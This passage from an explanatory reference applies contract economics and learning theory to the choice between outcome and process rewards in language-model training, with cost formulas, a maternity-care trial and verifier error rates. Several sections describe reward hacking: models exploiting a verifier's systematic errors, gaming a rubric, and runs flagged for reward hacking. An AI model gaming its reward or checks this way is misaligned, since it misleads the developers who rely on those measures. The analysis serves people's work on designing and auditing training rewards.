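The rate is positive because the firm wants some effort every day, even though the measure rewards effort most on the days when it is worth least. The rate is below 1 because strong pay draws the most effort on those same days. Everyone in the model is risk-neutral, so the rate is not kept below 1 to insure the worker.

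The same numbers show what paying for effort would achieve if the firm could observe it. The table leaves out the cost of measuring.

| What the firm pays for | Effort on days when it adds 10 | Effort on days when it adds 5 | Average net value (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10 | 5 | 31.25 |
| Measured profit, at a rate of 1 | 5 | 10 | 18.75 |
| Measured profit, at a rate of 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 20.00 |
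| Effort, at 7.50 dollars a unit | 7.5 | 7.5 | 28.13 |
| Effort and measured profit | 10 | 5 | 31.25 |

Economists call the loss from paying for the wrong measure "distortion". Here it is 11.25 dollars even at the best piece rate. Paying for effort loses only about 3 dollars, which comes from the salesperson working equally hard on both kinds of day. Paying for effort is better unless observing effort costs over 8 dollars more than measuring profit. If the monthly figure rose and fell exactly in line with long-run value, the best piece rate would be 1 and paying for output would achieve the ideal, while paying for effort would still give 28.13 dollars. A good measure therefore has to be accurate on average and reward effort most when effort is most valuable.

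The last row uses a contract that Autor describes. It pays one rate on the profit that a given amount of effort usually produces and another on any difference between the actual profit and that usual profit. In this example the second rate is −1, so the salesperson loses a dollar for each dollar of profit above the usual amount. The contract deducts this money because an unusually large monthly profit for the effort is a sign that the customers would have bought anyway.

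Autor's notes cite a real example of bad timing in sales. Paul Oyer compared Tandem and Stratus, two competing computer companies whose financial years ended in different quarters. Each company's sales jumped at the end of its own financial year, so general business conditions can't explain the pattern. Autor thinks gaming by managers is the most likely explanation.

### Tasks the measure leaves out

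A performance measure may leave out parts of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing and teach what the tests covered instead.

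Suppose a teacher finds an hour of teaching writing exactly as tiring as an hour of teaching tested skills. If the hour on tested skills pays even slightly more, the teacher will earn the most by spending every hour on them. To get some of both, the school has to pay the same for each. If it can't measure writing, it can't pay extra for it, so it can't pay extra for test scores either. A fixed wage can therefore be best even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to bonuses.

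This holds only if teachers do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and the untested skills are valuable. The tasks must also compete for the teacher's time or attention. If practising for the test also improved pupils' writing, a bonus for test scores could help both. A bonus does less harm when the tasks compete less.

The same problem arises in factories. Workers paid by the piece may produce more at the expense of quality. If inspectors check the quality, workers may instead wear out the firm's machines, much as Allen and Lueck's tenants wear out the soil. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also fits the electronics industry, where firms were more likely to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents when some of the work was hard to measure.

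One remedy is to divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the remaining tasks, with weak incentives. Another remedy is to restrict what people can do instead of the job. An employer can let a salesperson on commission run personal errands during working hours, since every errand costs the salesperson money, but has more reason to stop an official on a fixed wage from doing the same.

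A model doesn't get tired or prefer leisure, so training doesn't meet the condition about attention in the same way. Developers instead need to know whether behaviour that raises the reward also damages something the reward doesn't measure. For example, a model can often pass a test suite sooner by writing code that nobody else can maintain.

### One task that nobody can watch

For some jobs, an employer who can monitor nearly all of the work may still do best to ignore that monitoring and pay only for output. Zhao (2008) reaches this conclusion in *All-or-Nothing Monitoring*, using a model in which the employer can observe output, knows the best action for every task and can monitor every task but one perfectly.

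Paying for steps can fail when the employer can't watch one important step. Suppose a catering firm can watch a cook wash, chop, season and cook the food, but not whether the cook puts it in the fridge overnight. If the firm pays only for the steps it can see, the cook gains nothing by using the fridge, and the food may spoil even if the cook does everything else perfectly. If pay depends on whether the food is good the next day, the cook has a reason to do every step properly.

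This explains why paying for output can beat paying for the observed steps, but not why the employer should avoid using both. An employer who can write any contract never loses by having more information, because the employer can leave it out of the contract. In a comment on Zhao's paper with the same main title, *All-or-Nothing Monitoring*, Chen (2010) makes a related objection. Zhao's contract relies on observations of effort that the employer cannot prove to an outsider, and Chen argues that this amounts to restricting the payment schemes the employer can use. He proposes other ways to analyse the problem.

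Chen's objection matters for training, because a developer can include any recorded score in the reward without having to prove anything to a court. Zhao's argument for discarding the step scores is therefore weaker in training. The catering example still applies to a developer who uses only step scores, because those scores can't reward what the overseer doesn't see.

### Paying maternity doctors in India

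These theories leave open how much the choice matters in practice. *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that compared the two kinds of pay among private doctors and other providers of maternity care in rural Karnataka, India. Of the 140 providers who signed up, 135 stayed to the end. Of these, 38 were paid for inputs, 53 were paid for outputs, and 44 were in a control group with no performance pay. All of them received the same official guidelines on maternity care.

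The working-paper version (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2019) describes the contracts. Input pay depended on how much of the recommended care patients received in five areas. In childbirth care, for example, a provider earned 750 rupees for each percentage point above 65%. Output pay depended on four bad outcomes: severe bleeding after birth (postpartum haemorrhage), pre-eclampsia, sepsis and the death of a newborn. A provider earned 850 rupees for each percentage point the haemorrhage rate was below 35%, and 15,000 rupees if no newborn died. The maximum under either contract was about 150,000 rupees (2,700 dollars), slightly more than 15% of a specialist's annual salary.

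The researchers measured both care and outcomes by interviewing 2,895 mothers, mostly one to three weeks after the birth. To choose reliable questions, they first sent nurses to observe 150 deliveries and compared the nurses' records with what the mothers said later. The contracts became void if providers sent risky patients elsewhere, and the researchers found no sign that any did. Patients in both paid groups were at higher risk than those in the control group, so the trial may understate the benefits.

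Haemorrhage affected 36.5% of patients in the control group. Input pay reduced the rate by 8.4 percentage points and output pay by 7.4, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Providers on both contracts were more likely to stock drugs that reduce bleeding. Neither contract clearly changed the other three outcomes. However, doctors can do little to prevent pre-eclampsia, and nearly all providers already wore gloves, which help prevent sepsis.

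Output pay had one apparent drawback. Providers who received it gave mothers less advice on caring for their newborns, whereas those on input pay gave about as much as the control group. The output contract paid for newborns' survival, but many providers thought that this depended on what families did at home. When asked before the trial which outcome most needed improving, 75% of providers chose haemorrhage and 9% chose newborn deaths. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that providers moved their effort to where they expected it to earn a reward, which fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. The result also shows that including a task in the contract may not keep agents working on it if they see little chance of earning the reward.

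Providers paid for outputs received 56,812 rupees on average, about four times the 13,850 paid for inputs, for a similar fall in haemorrhage. J-PAL's *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, a research network's summary of the trial, concludes that paying for inputs was more cost-effective. Mohanan and colleagues limit that conclusion to these particular contracts, because a less generous output contract might have worked as well. The 15,000-rupee bonus for newborns' survival shows how much the terms mattered. At the control group's death rate of 1.2%, a provider with 21 patients in the survey would earn the bonus about three times in four without changing anything. That makes it worth more than 11,000 rupees on average, most of the average input payment.

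The fourfold gap in payments also has little bearing on the cost of training. Giving a model a high reward costs the developer no more than giving it a low one, so only the measurement is expensive. Both contracts in the trial relied on the same interviews, and the payments don't include what it would cost to measure care or outcomes alone.

The researchers also expected skill to matter more under output pay. Providers following guidelines all do the same things, while output pay rewards those who know which treatments suit their patients. In the working paper, providers with advanced obstetric training had haemorrhage rates 9.4 points lower than less qualified providers under output pay, after subtracting any difference between the two kinds of provider in the control group. The standard error was 5.2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point advantage to a slight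 disadvantage. Adjusting for the better equipment in the more qualified providers' clinics barely changed the estimate but raised the standard error to 6.9 points. These providers were also more likely to report trying new strategies.

The corresponding estimate under input pay was 5.4 points in the same direction, also with a wide margin of error. This weakens the working paper's conclusion that qualifications made a difference under output pay but not under input pay. The published abstract reports only that highly qualified providers "may have performed better" under output pay. The output group had only about 34 providers with advanced training and 19 without, too few to estimate the effect of skill precisely.

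## A cost comparison for training

Unlike the bonuses for Karnataka's doctors, a reward in training costs the developer nothing, and other parts of the contract analogy fail too. The comparison of costs still applies, and the hardest part to estimate is how many attempts each kind of reward needs.

### Where the contract analogy fails

A tenant or an employee can turn down an offer, so a contract has to leave them at least as well off as their next best option. If their pay depends on luck, the contract usually has to pay them extra for the risk. A model can't turn down its rewards, so their general level hardly matters. In the REINFORCE formula, the baseline b cancels any constant that a developer adds to every reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used relative of REINFORCE, compares several attempts at the same prompt and divides by the spread of their rewards, so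 doubling every reward also changes nothing.

One of the economists' remedies therefore doesn't work under GRPO. Baker's firm limited the damage from a misleading sales figure by cutting the piece rate to 0.8, but a developer who multiplies a single reward by 0.8 gets the same training as before. To weaken the incentive, the developer has to stop training sooner or add a second term, such as a penalty for moving far from the original model.

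Unlike a worker who has been promised a bonus, a model can't adjust its behavior to a reward in advance, so the developer also pays for the attempts that fail.

A model also can't own what it produces. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, discuss a standard result about contracts that can't cover everything. If the agent's decisions that the contract doesn't cover matter most to the joint profit, the best arrangement may be to sell the agent the firm. The equivalent for an AI system would be a reward that matches everything people value, which nobody knows how to write. They suggest moving part of the way. For example, the reward for a system that tags photographs on a social network could also depend on the size of the network, advertising revenue or bad publicity. Such measures may leave out less of what the company wants, but they arrive slowly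 and depend on many things besides the tagging, so learning from them would probably take far more attempts.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that a designer sets the system's goal without bargaining with the system. They argue that the economics still applies, because a reward that differs from what people want creates a conflict of interest even if nobody intended one. They expect such differences to be routine because designers can't foresee every situation, and describing all the ones they do foresee would cost too much.

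Employers have the same difficulty, but law and custom help them by adding unwritten terms to a contract. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from earlier work on AI safety, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the contract has no term about vases. The robot's reward contains only what its designer put there. A language model has at least been trained on text about vases and why people dislike breaking them, but a reward that ignores breakages gives it no reason in training to use that knowledge.

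Most contract models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. An AI model in training may find an action that nobody thought of. The economics can therefore explain why a poor measure causes losses, but it can't give an upper limit for them.

### Noise costs attempts

A model is like a tenant who doesn't mind risk, because the developer never has to compensate it for an unlucky score. Noisy measurement still raises the cost of training, because the algorithm needs more attempts to tell good ones from bad ones.

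Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how much noise slows training with GRPO. They define J as the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. If p is the probability that the model's next attempt is wrong, then in their simplest model

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where t counts updates, η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the reward. When J is positive, wrong attempts die out, and noise affects only how long this takes. When J is zero, nothing improves on average, and when it is negative, the wrong attempts take over. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

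A verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8. In a numerical solution of the equation, a model that starts out wrong half the time needs about 1.4 times as many updates with this verifier as with a perfect one to get down to 10% wrong, and about 2.3 times as many to get down to 1%. The same noise therefore slows training by a larger factor when the developer wants higher accuracy.

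This calculation assumes that all wrong attempts are equally likely to pass. If the verifier instead always accepted one kind of wrong attempt, training would favour that kind over correct attempts, which pass only 90% of the time. Collecting more attempts can compensate for random errors, but here it would make the model worse, because the model would learn to exploit the verifier's error.

### Adding up the costs

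The rule for comparing rewards used from here on is this reference's own. Let n be the number of attempts that training needs to reach a given standard, g the cost of generating one attempt and m the cost of measuring it. Let D be the distortion loss, the value the developer loses because the trained model pursues the measure where it differs from what the developer wants. Then

$$\text{total cost} = n(g + m) + D$$

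and the developer should choose the reward with the lower total. If an attempt has T steps and checking each costs c, a process reward has m = Tc. A one-off expense, such as labels for training a PRM, can be added to the total or spread over the attempts.

Write m for the cost of an outcome check alone, and let r be the number of attempts that training on outcomes needs for each attempt that training on steps needs. If the distortion losses are equal, the process reward is cheaper when

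$$g + Tc < r(g + m), \quad\text{or}\quad c < \frac{rm + (r-1)g}{T}$$

If r is 1, step checks save no attempts, so they are worth buying only if all T of them together cost less than one outcome check. If r is greater than 1, the limit on c rises with g, because every attempt saved also saves the cost of generating it. Expensive step checks are therefore easier to justify for an agent that works for hours than for a model answering a short question.

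Even when checking the outcome is free (m = 0), a process reward is worth its cost if checking all the steps of an attempt costs less than r − 1 times as much as generating the attempt.

Developers can at least estimate g, m and c before they start, but they usually don't know r. They can use the rule to calculate the value r has to exceed, which is (g + Tc)/(g + m). For 20 steps, with each step check costing as much as an outcome check and generation costing ten times as much, r has to be above 30/11, or about 2.7. If generation is free, r has to be above 20.

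### Can outcomes teach as much as steps?

Outcome rewards make credit assignment harder, so r ought to be well above 1 for long tasks. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show that the disadvantage is smaller than many researchers had assumed. They start with stored attempts, each labelled only with its total reward. They use regression to estimate step rewards that add up as closely as possible to those totals, then feed the estimates to an algorithm designed for step rewards.

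Let V(π) be the true average reward of a policy π, meaning a way of choosing steps, and let V̂(π) be its average reward according to the regression. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where |ℛ| is the number of reward functions the regression chooses among and the symbol ≲ leaves out a constant. C measures how well the stored attempts cover the policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some step in some situation and how often the stored attempts do.

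A number of attempts n proportional to T³C/ε² is enough to bring the error below ε. Methods that learn from step rewards need a number proportional to C/ε², so outcome data is no harder to learn from "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where T is the horizon. This is a strong theoretical result because it rules out a penalty that doubles with every added step. It is much less reassuring to someone paying for attempts, since T³ is 8,000 for 20 steps. That is an upper limit, so the real penalty could be anywhere from none to ruinous.

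Coverage is also a problem for language models. Suppose the stored attempts choose at random between two options at each of 20 steps. If the right choice depends only on which step it is, the best option appears half the time at every step, and C is 2. But a language model's situation is normally all the text so far, so any particular sequence of 20 choices appears about once in a million attempts, and C is about a million. Jia and colleagues note this problem when they apply their result to direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on comparisons between whole answers. Methods that use step rewards need coverage too, so the comparison between the two kinds of reward still holds, but neither guarantee is of much practical use when C is this large.

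The regression also relies on the total being the sum of the step rewards. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, show how much this matters. They divide each attempt into equal segments and give feedback at the end of each. When the feedback is the sum of the rewards in the segment, using more segments barely speeds up learning. When it is a thumbs up or thumbs down, more segments help a great deal. The bound on the reward lost during learning then contains the factor

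$$\exp\left(\frac{T r_{\max}}{2k}\right)$$

where k is the number of segments and r_max is the largest reward a step can have. If T × r_max is 10, this factor is about 148 for one verdict per attempt, 12 for two and 2.7 for five.

A long segment can be so good or so bad overall that it almost always gets the same verdict, whatever the model does at any one step. Similarly, when GRPO uses pass-or-fail rewards and every attempt at a prompt fails, each reward equals the average and the update is zero. Step rewards can still distinguish between these attempts, so they may save the most on problems that the model almost never solves.

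These results concern stored attempts or simplified feedback. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chen, Jia and colleagues study a learner that gathers its own attempts, as models in training do. They give an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone and needs a number of attempts again proportional to T³/ε², multiplied by a measure of how varied the possible situations are. They also construct a two-step problem in which the attempts needed to learn from outcomes alone grow exponentially with d, the number of parameters in the reward. With step rewards, existing algorithms need only about d²/ε² attempts. The exponential growth is consistent with the algorithm's T³/ε² result because the measure of variety can be enormous.

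Jia and colleagues conclude that if process rewards do better in practice, the likely cause is the learning algorithm rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. This may be right, but it doesn't help a developer using GRPO. Their proofs use algorithms that estimate step rewards or the value of each situation, whereas GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in an attempt the same credit. The relevant r for the cost rule is the one for the algorithm the developer will run.

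### How many attempts step labels save

Other results concern learning from examples. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) imagine an expert who writes T symbols by repeatedly applying an unknown rule, and a learner who must predict the last symbol. The learner sees either the last symbol of each example or the whole chain. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) had already shown that the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to T when the learner sees only the last symbol, and is nearly independent of T when it sees the whole chain.

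Hanneke and colleagues assume that the expert's rule comes from a class with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how complicated the candidate rules are. They show that the number of examples needed doesn't depend on T at all when the learner sees whole chains. When it sees only the last symbols, the number can grow at essentially any rate between constant and proportional to T, depending on the class of rules. For 20 steps, ignoring constant factors, this would put r anywhere from 1 to 20. This evidence is indirect because the learner sees an expert's correct steps, while a model trained on process rewards sees scores for its own steps, which give it less information about what it should have done instead.

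*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), puts the saving from step labels at a factor of about T/ln T for T steps, or 6.7 for 20 steps. This figure applies only if two models can give the same final answers while reasoning differently, which is usually true of language models. It is for training a verifier to judge attempts, and the saving may differ when training the model that makes them.

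In Guo's comparison, one example with step labels is a whole attempt with every step labeled. Training on steps uses 6.7 times fewer attempts, but each has 20 labels instead of one, so the total number of labels is about three times as high.

The proof also doesn't establish as large an advantage for step labels as the formula gives. For N examples, Guo bounds the error from above by a multiple of T ln(N/T)/N with step labels, and from below by the same multiple of T ln N/N with outcome labels. For 20 steps and a million examples, these bounds differ by a factor of about 1.3, whereas the formula gives 6.7. The sample counts in the thesis's appendix would even imply that outcome labels need fewer examples. Guo's experiment supports the formula better. On competition mathematics problems averaging 14.3 steps, a verifier needed 4.8 times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels.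 The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for errors in the step labels. The formula is therefore a plausible guess that agrees with one experiment.

For attempts with 20 steps, the table gives the highest price worth paying for a step check, as a multiple of the price of an outcome check. It assumes equal distortion losses.

| r | Where the value comes from | Limit if generation is free | Limit if generation costs ten outcome checks |
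|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step labels save nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4.8 | Guo's measurement, on shorter attempts | 0.24 | 2.1 |
| 6.7 | T/ln T | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| 20 | Attempts grow in proportion to T | 1 | 10.5 |

With r = 6.7, a step check has to cost less than about a third of an outcome check if generation is free. If generating an attempt costs as much as ten outcome checks, a step check can cost up to about 3.2 of them. The uncertainty about r matters as much as the uncertainty about g. In the last column, the most a step check can cost ranges from a twentieth of an outcome check to more than ten outcome checks.

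Suppose that generating an attempt costs 10 cents, checking its outcome costs 1 cent, and checking each of its 20 steps costs 5 cents. Training needs 10,000 attempts with outcome rewards or 1,500 with process rewards. The outcome reward then costs 10,000 × $0.11 = $1,100, and the process reward costs 1,500 × $1.10 = $1,650. The outcome reward is $550 cheaper, which is consistent with the table because 5 cents per step is above the limit of about 3.2 cents. But if the outcome reward's distortion loss exceeds the process reward's by more than $550, the process reward is the better choice. In a model that many people use, an undetected bad habit could easily cost more than that.

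### Detailed or summary labels

So far the developer has chosen one kind of measurement for the whole of training, but it is also possible to buy some of each. Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, analyse this choice for labels. A reviewer can score an answer separately on K components, such as accuracy, relevance and style, or give a single overall score, which is a weighted total of the components plus some random error. The buyer wants to predict all K scores for new answers. Whether overall scores are worth buying depends on

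$$\lambda = \frac{P_{\text{det}}\;\sigma_{\text{det}}^2\,\sum_k w_k^2}{P_{\text{sum}}\;\sigma_{\text{sum}}^2}$$

P_det is the price of a complete detailed label, and P_sum is the price of a summary label. The σ² terms are the variances of the random error in each component score and in the summary. The weight of component k is w_k, and the weights add up to 1. λ is the information per dollar that summary labels give about the weighted total, divided by the information per dollar that detailed labels give about it.

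Suppose the buyer knows the weights and spends a share η of the budget on summaries. Predicting K scores means learning K separate combinations of them. Summaries provide information about one combination, the weighted total, and the other K − 1 depend entirely on detailed labels. The squared prediction error is then proportional to

$$\frac{K-1}{1-\eta} + \frac{1}{1-\eta+\lambda\eta}$$

Moving the first small part of the budget to summaries raises the first term at the rate K − 1 and changes the second at the rate 1 − λ. The sum of these rates is K − λ, so summaries are worth buying only if λ is greater than K.

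The answer changes if the buyer cares only about the weighted total. Xu and colleagues don't treat this case, but it follows from their formula. The K − 1 other combinations no longer matter, so the first term disappears. As η rises, the second term falls if λ is above 1 and rises if λ is below 1. The threshold is therefore 1 instead of K, and the buyer should spend the whole budget on whichever label gives more information per dollar about the total.

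With five equally weighted components, the squared weights add up to 5 × (1/5)² = 1/5. If each component score is as noisy as a summary, λ is therefore a fifth of the price ratio P_det/P_sum. A buyer who needs all five scores should buy summaries only if a detailed label costs more than 25 times as much as a summary. A buyer who needs only the total should switch to summaries once the price ratio exceeds 5, because averaging five independent scores cuts the error variance to a fifth, making one detailed label as informative about the total as five summaries. This corresponds to the last row of the table, where r equals the number of steps.

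Even above the first threshold, summaries reduce the prediction error only slightly. At a price ratio of 50, the best share of the budget to spend on summaries is about 5%, according to the formulas in Xu and colleagues' paper, and this reduces the error by 2%. With five components the reduction can never reach 20%, however cheap summaries become, because four of the five combinations still need detailed labels. If the buyer doesn't know the weights, some of the information in the summaries is used to estimate them, and the threshold for λ rises from K to dK/(d − K + 1), where d is the number of features used to predict the scores. With six features and five components, the threshold is 15, equivalent to a price ratio of 75.

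Xu and colleagues assume that the answers being labelled are free, but a developer training a model has to pay to generate each attempt. If every label needs a new attempt, the generation cost g should be added to both prices. This brings the ratio between them closer to 1 and favours detailed labels. When generation costs ten times as much as a summary, the buyer who needs only the total should switch to summaries once a detailed label costs more than 45 times as much as a summary, rather than 5 times. For the buyer who needs every component, the threshold rises from 25 times to 265.

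A developer who wants only correct answers is like the buyer who needs the total, while one who wants sound proofs is closer to the buyer who needs every component. But the thresholds depend on the result being a weighted sum of the parts, which fits an essay's overall grade better than the answer to a calculation. In the badge problem, for example, the attempt that cancelled digits and the one that added wrongly each got four of five steps right, but only one reached 320.

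## What it costs to measure a result

In the cost comparison, a single number, m, stood for the whole cost of an outcome check. In practice, a developer has to choose which result to measure, build a verifier, run it on each attempt, wait for the verdict and find out how often the verdict is wrong. Some of these costs occur once and others recur with every attempt, so the same check can be very expensive or nearly free depending on how often the developer uses it.

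### Building once and running many times

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, distinguish rewards that need a person to judge each attempt from rewards that come from a reusable verifier. If a verifier costs F to build and v to run, its average cost over N attempts is

$$m = v + \frac{F}{N}$$

For a model learning to write legal memos, the graders may be attorneys, whom recruiters offer $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, a company that supplies such experts, passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to them, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). At that rate, an hour of the attorney's time costs the developer about $600.

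Suppose the attorney takes half an hour to grade a memo, at a cost of $300. The attorney could instead spend four hours writing a rubric, which lists criteria and the points for each, and a language model could then apply it for 5 cents a memo.

| Attempts at the task | Attorney grades each one | Model applies the attorney's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | $2,400.05 |
| 8 | $300 | $300.05 |
| 80 | $300 | $30.05 |
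| 1,000 | $300 | $2.45 |

The rubric is cheaper from the ninth attempt on. But it fits only one task, and a model stops learning from a task once all its attempts pass. If GRPO goes through the tasks ten times and generates eight attempts at each task every time, each rubric is used for 80 attempts. A developer who wants 1,000 different legal tasks needs 1,000 rubrics, which cost $2.4 million, but only one program to apply them.

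Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a record of every operation in a workplace task. The developer then has the further expense of turning the record into a task with a verifier, which industry totals don't isolate. For example, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) puts the spending of six Chinese laboratories with American data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year, but gives no separate figure for training environments, the simulated workplaces in which agents practise.

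### From answer keys to results that never arrive

An answer key is the cheapest verifier. Someone has to supply the answers, but comparing a model's answers with them costs almost nothing. The usual problem is that the checking program rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. In another, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correctly rewritten answers. Choosing the checker's settings carefully can improve the measurement at little cost.

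Proof checkers also cost little to run, and they examine every line. Writing the theorem in a formal language is the expensive part. Lean, a widely used checker, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five collections of formal problems produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

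Unit tests cost more because the computer has to run the program and somebody has to think of cases that would expose a mistake. When researchers gave HumanEval, a collection of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%. Writing better tests isn't always expensive. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 faulty coding tasks for $3.60. But when language models wrote repairs without a safeguard like the one in that procedure, 61.9% of the new tests wrongly rejected the reference solution. Huxiu reports that an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software repairs, found substantial faults in 59.4%, and that OpenAI stopped using the set.

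For long tasks, running the verifier may take less work than the repairs and review that go with it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the nonprofit tests agents on software work. METR gives each model six runs at every task, about 1,000 in all. The runs take about a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people review runs that software or staff have flagged as possible reward hacking. These delays occur even though METR designed the tasks for automatic scoring. A developer who needs tens of thousands of attempts can review only a sample this carefully.

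Expert grading is next in price, whether the expert reads each attempt or writes a rubric for a model to apply. Using a rubric this way introduces errors from both the model and the rubric. Measured against a panel of leading models, one weak judge model grading medical answers wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and missed 6.8% of met ones. A stronger judge can reduce such errors but can't fix a rubric that omits important criteria. In one experiment, training with a strong judge produced a model whose answers scored well on the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the answers of the model from before training on 78.4% of prompts.

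Some results take months to arrive. If a model writes marketing plans and the reward depends on sales 90 days later, the developer can complete only four rounds of training a year. With a test suite that takes ten minutes, the developer could complete more than 50,000 rounds. Trying many plans at once provides more data in each round but doesn't shorten the wait. Other results can never be measured at all. Nobody learns how a rejected merger would have turned out, so the developer can't grade the advice to reject it by its outcome.

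These costs may affect what models learn to do well. METR (2026) found in a June progress report that agents completed software projects worth days or weeks of an expert's time where progress was cheap to verify, but did much worse where the work needed strategic judgement. For METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on longer and more open-ended work, including designing new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers had to score the designs themselves and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the idea that developers train most where measurement is cheap, although judgement may also be harder to learn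 for other reasons.

### How far downstream to measure

A coding agent's work has a series of results. The program passes its tests, a colleague accepts it, the company releases it and customers download it. The developer can reward the agent for any of these.

Measures taken close to the work, such as coding activity, are quick and easy to collect, but they can rise without much improvement in later results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity*. METR reports a similar gap in testing, where agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

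*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time on benchmarks and in real work. The benchmark estimate is 33 times the length OpenAI observed inside the company and 41 times Google's figure. Naam derived the benchmark lengths from another capability index, so the ratios are rough.

A gap between two measures doesn't prove that the nearer one is misleading. Companies may release few of their new programs because reviewers are busy or managers are waiting for a launch date. An agent rewarded for releases would then lose reward for delays it didn't cause.

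Suppose better training raises the share of programs that pass their tests from 40% to 50%, but raises the share that reach customers only from 30% to 33%. By the usual statistical standard (5% significance and 80% power), the developer needs about 385 programs from each version of the model to detect the first change and about 3,800 to detect the second. The developer must also wait longer to find out which programs reach customers.

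Rewarding a more distant result is worthwhile when it reduces the distortion loss by more than it adds in attempts and delay. Often it is cheaper to reward the near result and measure the distant one occasionally. For example, if more programs pass their tests but customers report just as many faults, the developer has reason to change the tests. A few hundred customer reports may be enough to show that faults haven't fallen.

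### The price of a wrong verdict

Verifier errors also add to the cost of a check. Let q be the share of attempts that are really correct, a the false-positive rate (the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts) and b the false-negative rate (the share of correct attempts that it rejects). Correct attempts earn the reward with probability 1 − b and wrong ones with probability a, so the average reward is

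$$q(1-b) + (1-q)a = a + (1-a-b)\,q$$

The baseline cancels the first a, so that term does no harm by itself. But the factor 1 − a − b, which Rad and colleagues call J, shrinks the reward for every real improvement.

The table applies the formula to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for three math verifiers. It compares a model that is right 40% of the time with one that is right 50%. The last column shows how many attempts it takes to tell the two models apart with each verifier, relative to the number it takes with a perfect verifier at the same confidence. This number is proportional to the variance of the reward divided by the square of the gap.

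| Verifier | a | b | Reward at q = 40% | Reward at q = 50% | Gap | Attempts, relative to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 1 |
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.358 | 0.448 | 0.090 | 1.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.255 | 0.314 | 0.059 | 2.4 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.050 | 4.0 |

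With the language model as judge, half of the signal disappears and the developer needs four times as many attempts. Suppose generating an attempt costs 10 cents and this judge costs 1 cent. The developer would then save money by switching to a checker as accurate as the rule-based one, even at a price of up to about 26 cents a check. (These multiples measure sampling noise, which the equation from Rad and colleagues leaves out because it follows the average update.)

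False positives are a particular problem on hard tasks, where most attempts are wrong. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, only 12% of the attempts that this judge rewards are correct. Two verifiers with the same J can therefore need very different amounts of data. At that 5% success rate, a verifier that wrongly accepts 20% of bad attempts needs nearly five times as much data as one that wrongly rejects 20% of good attempts. On easy tasks, where the model succeeds 95% of the time, the verifier that rejects good attempts needs more data.

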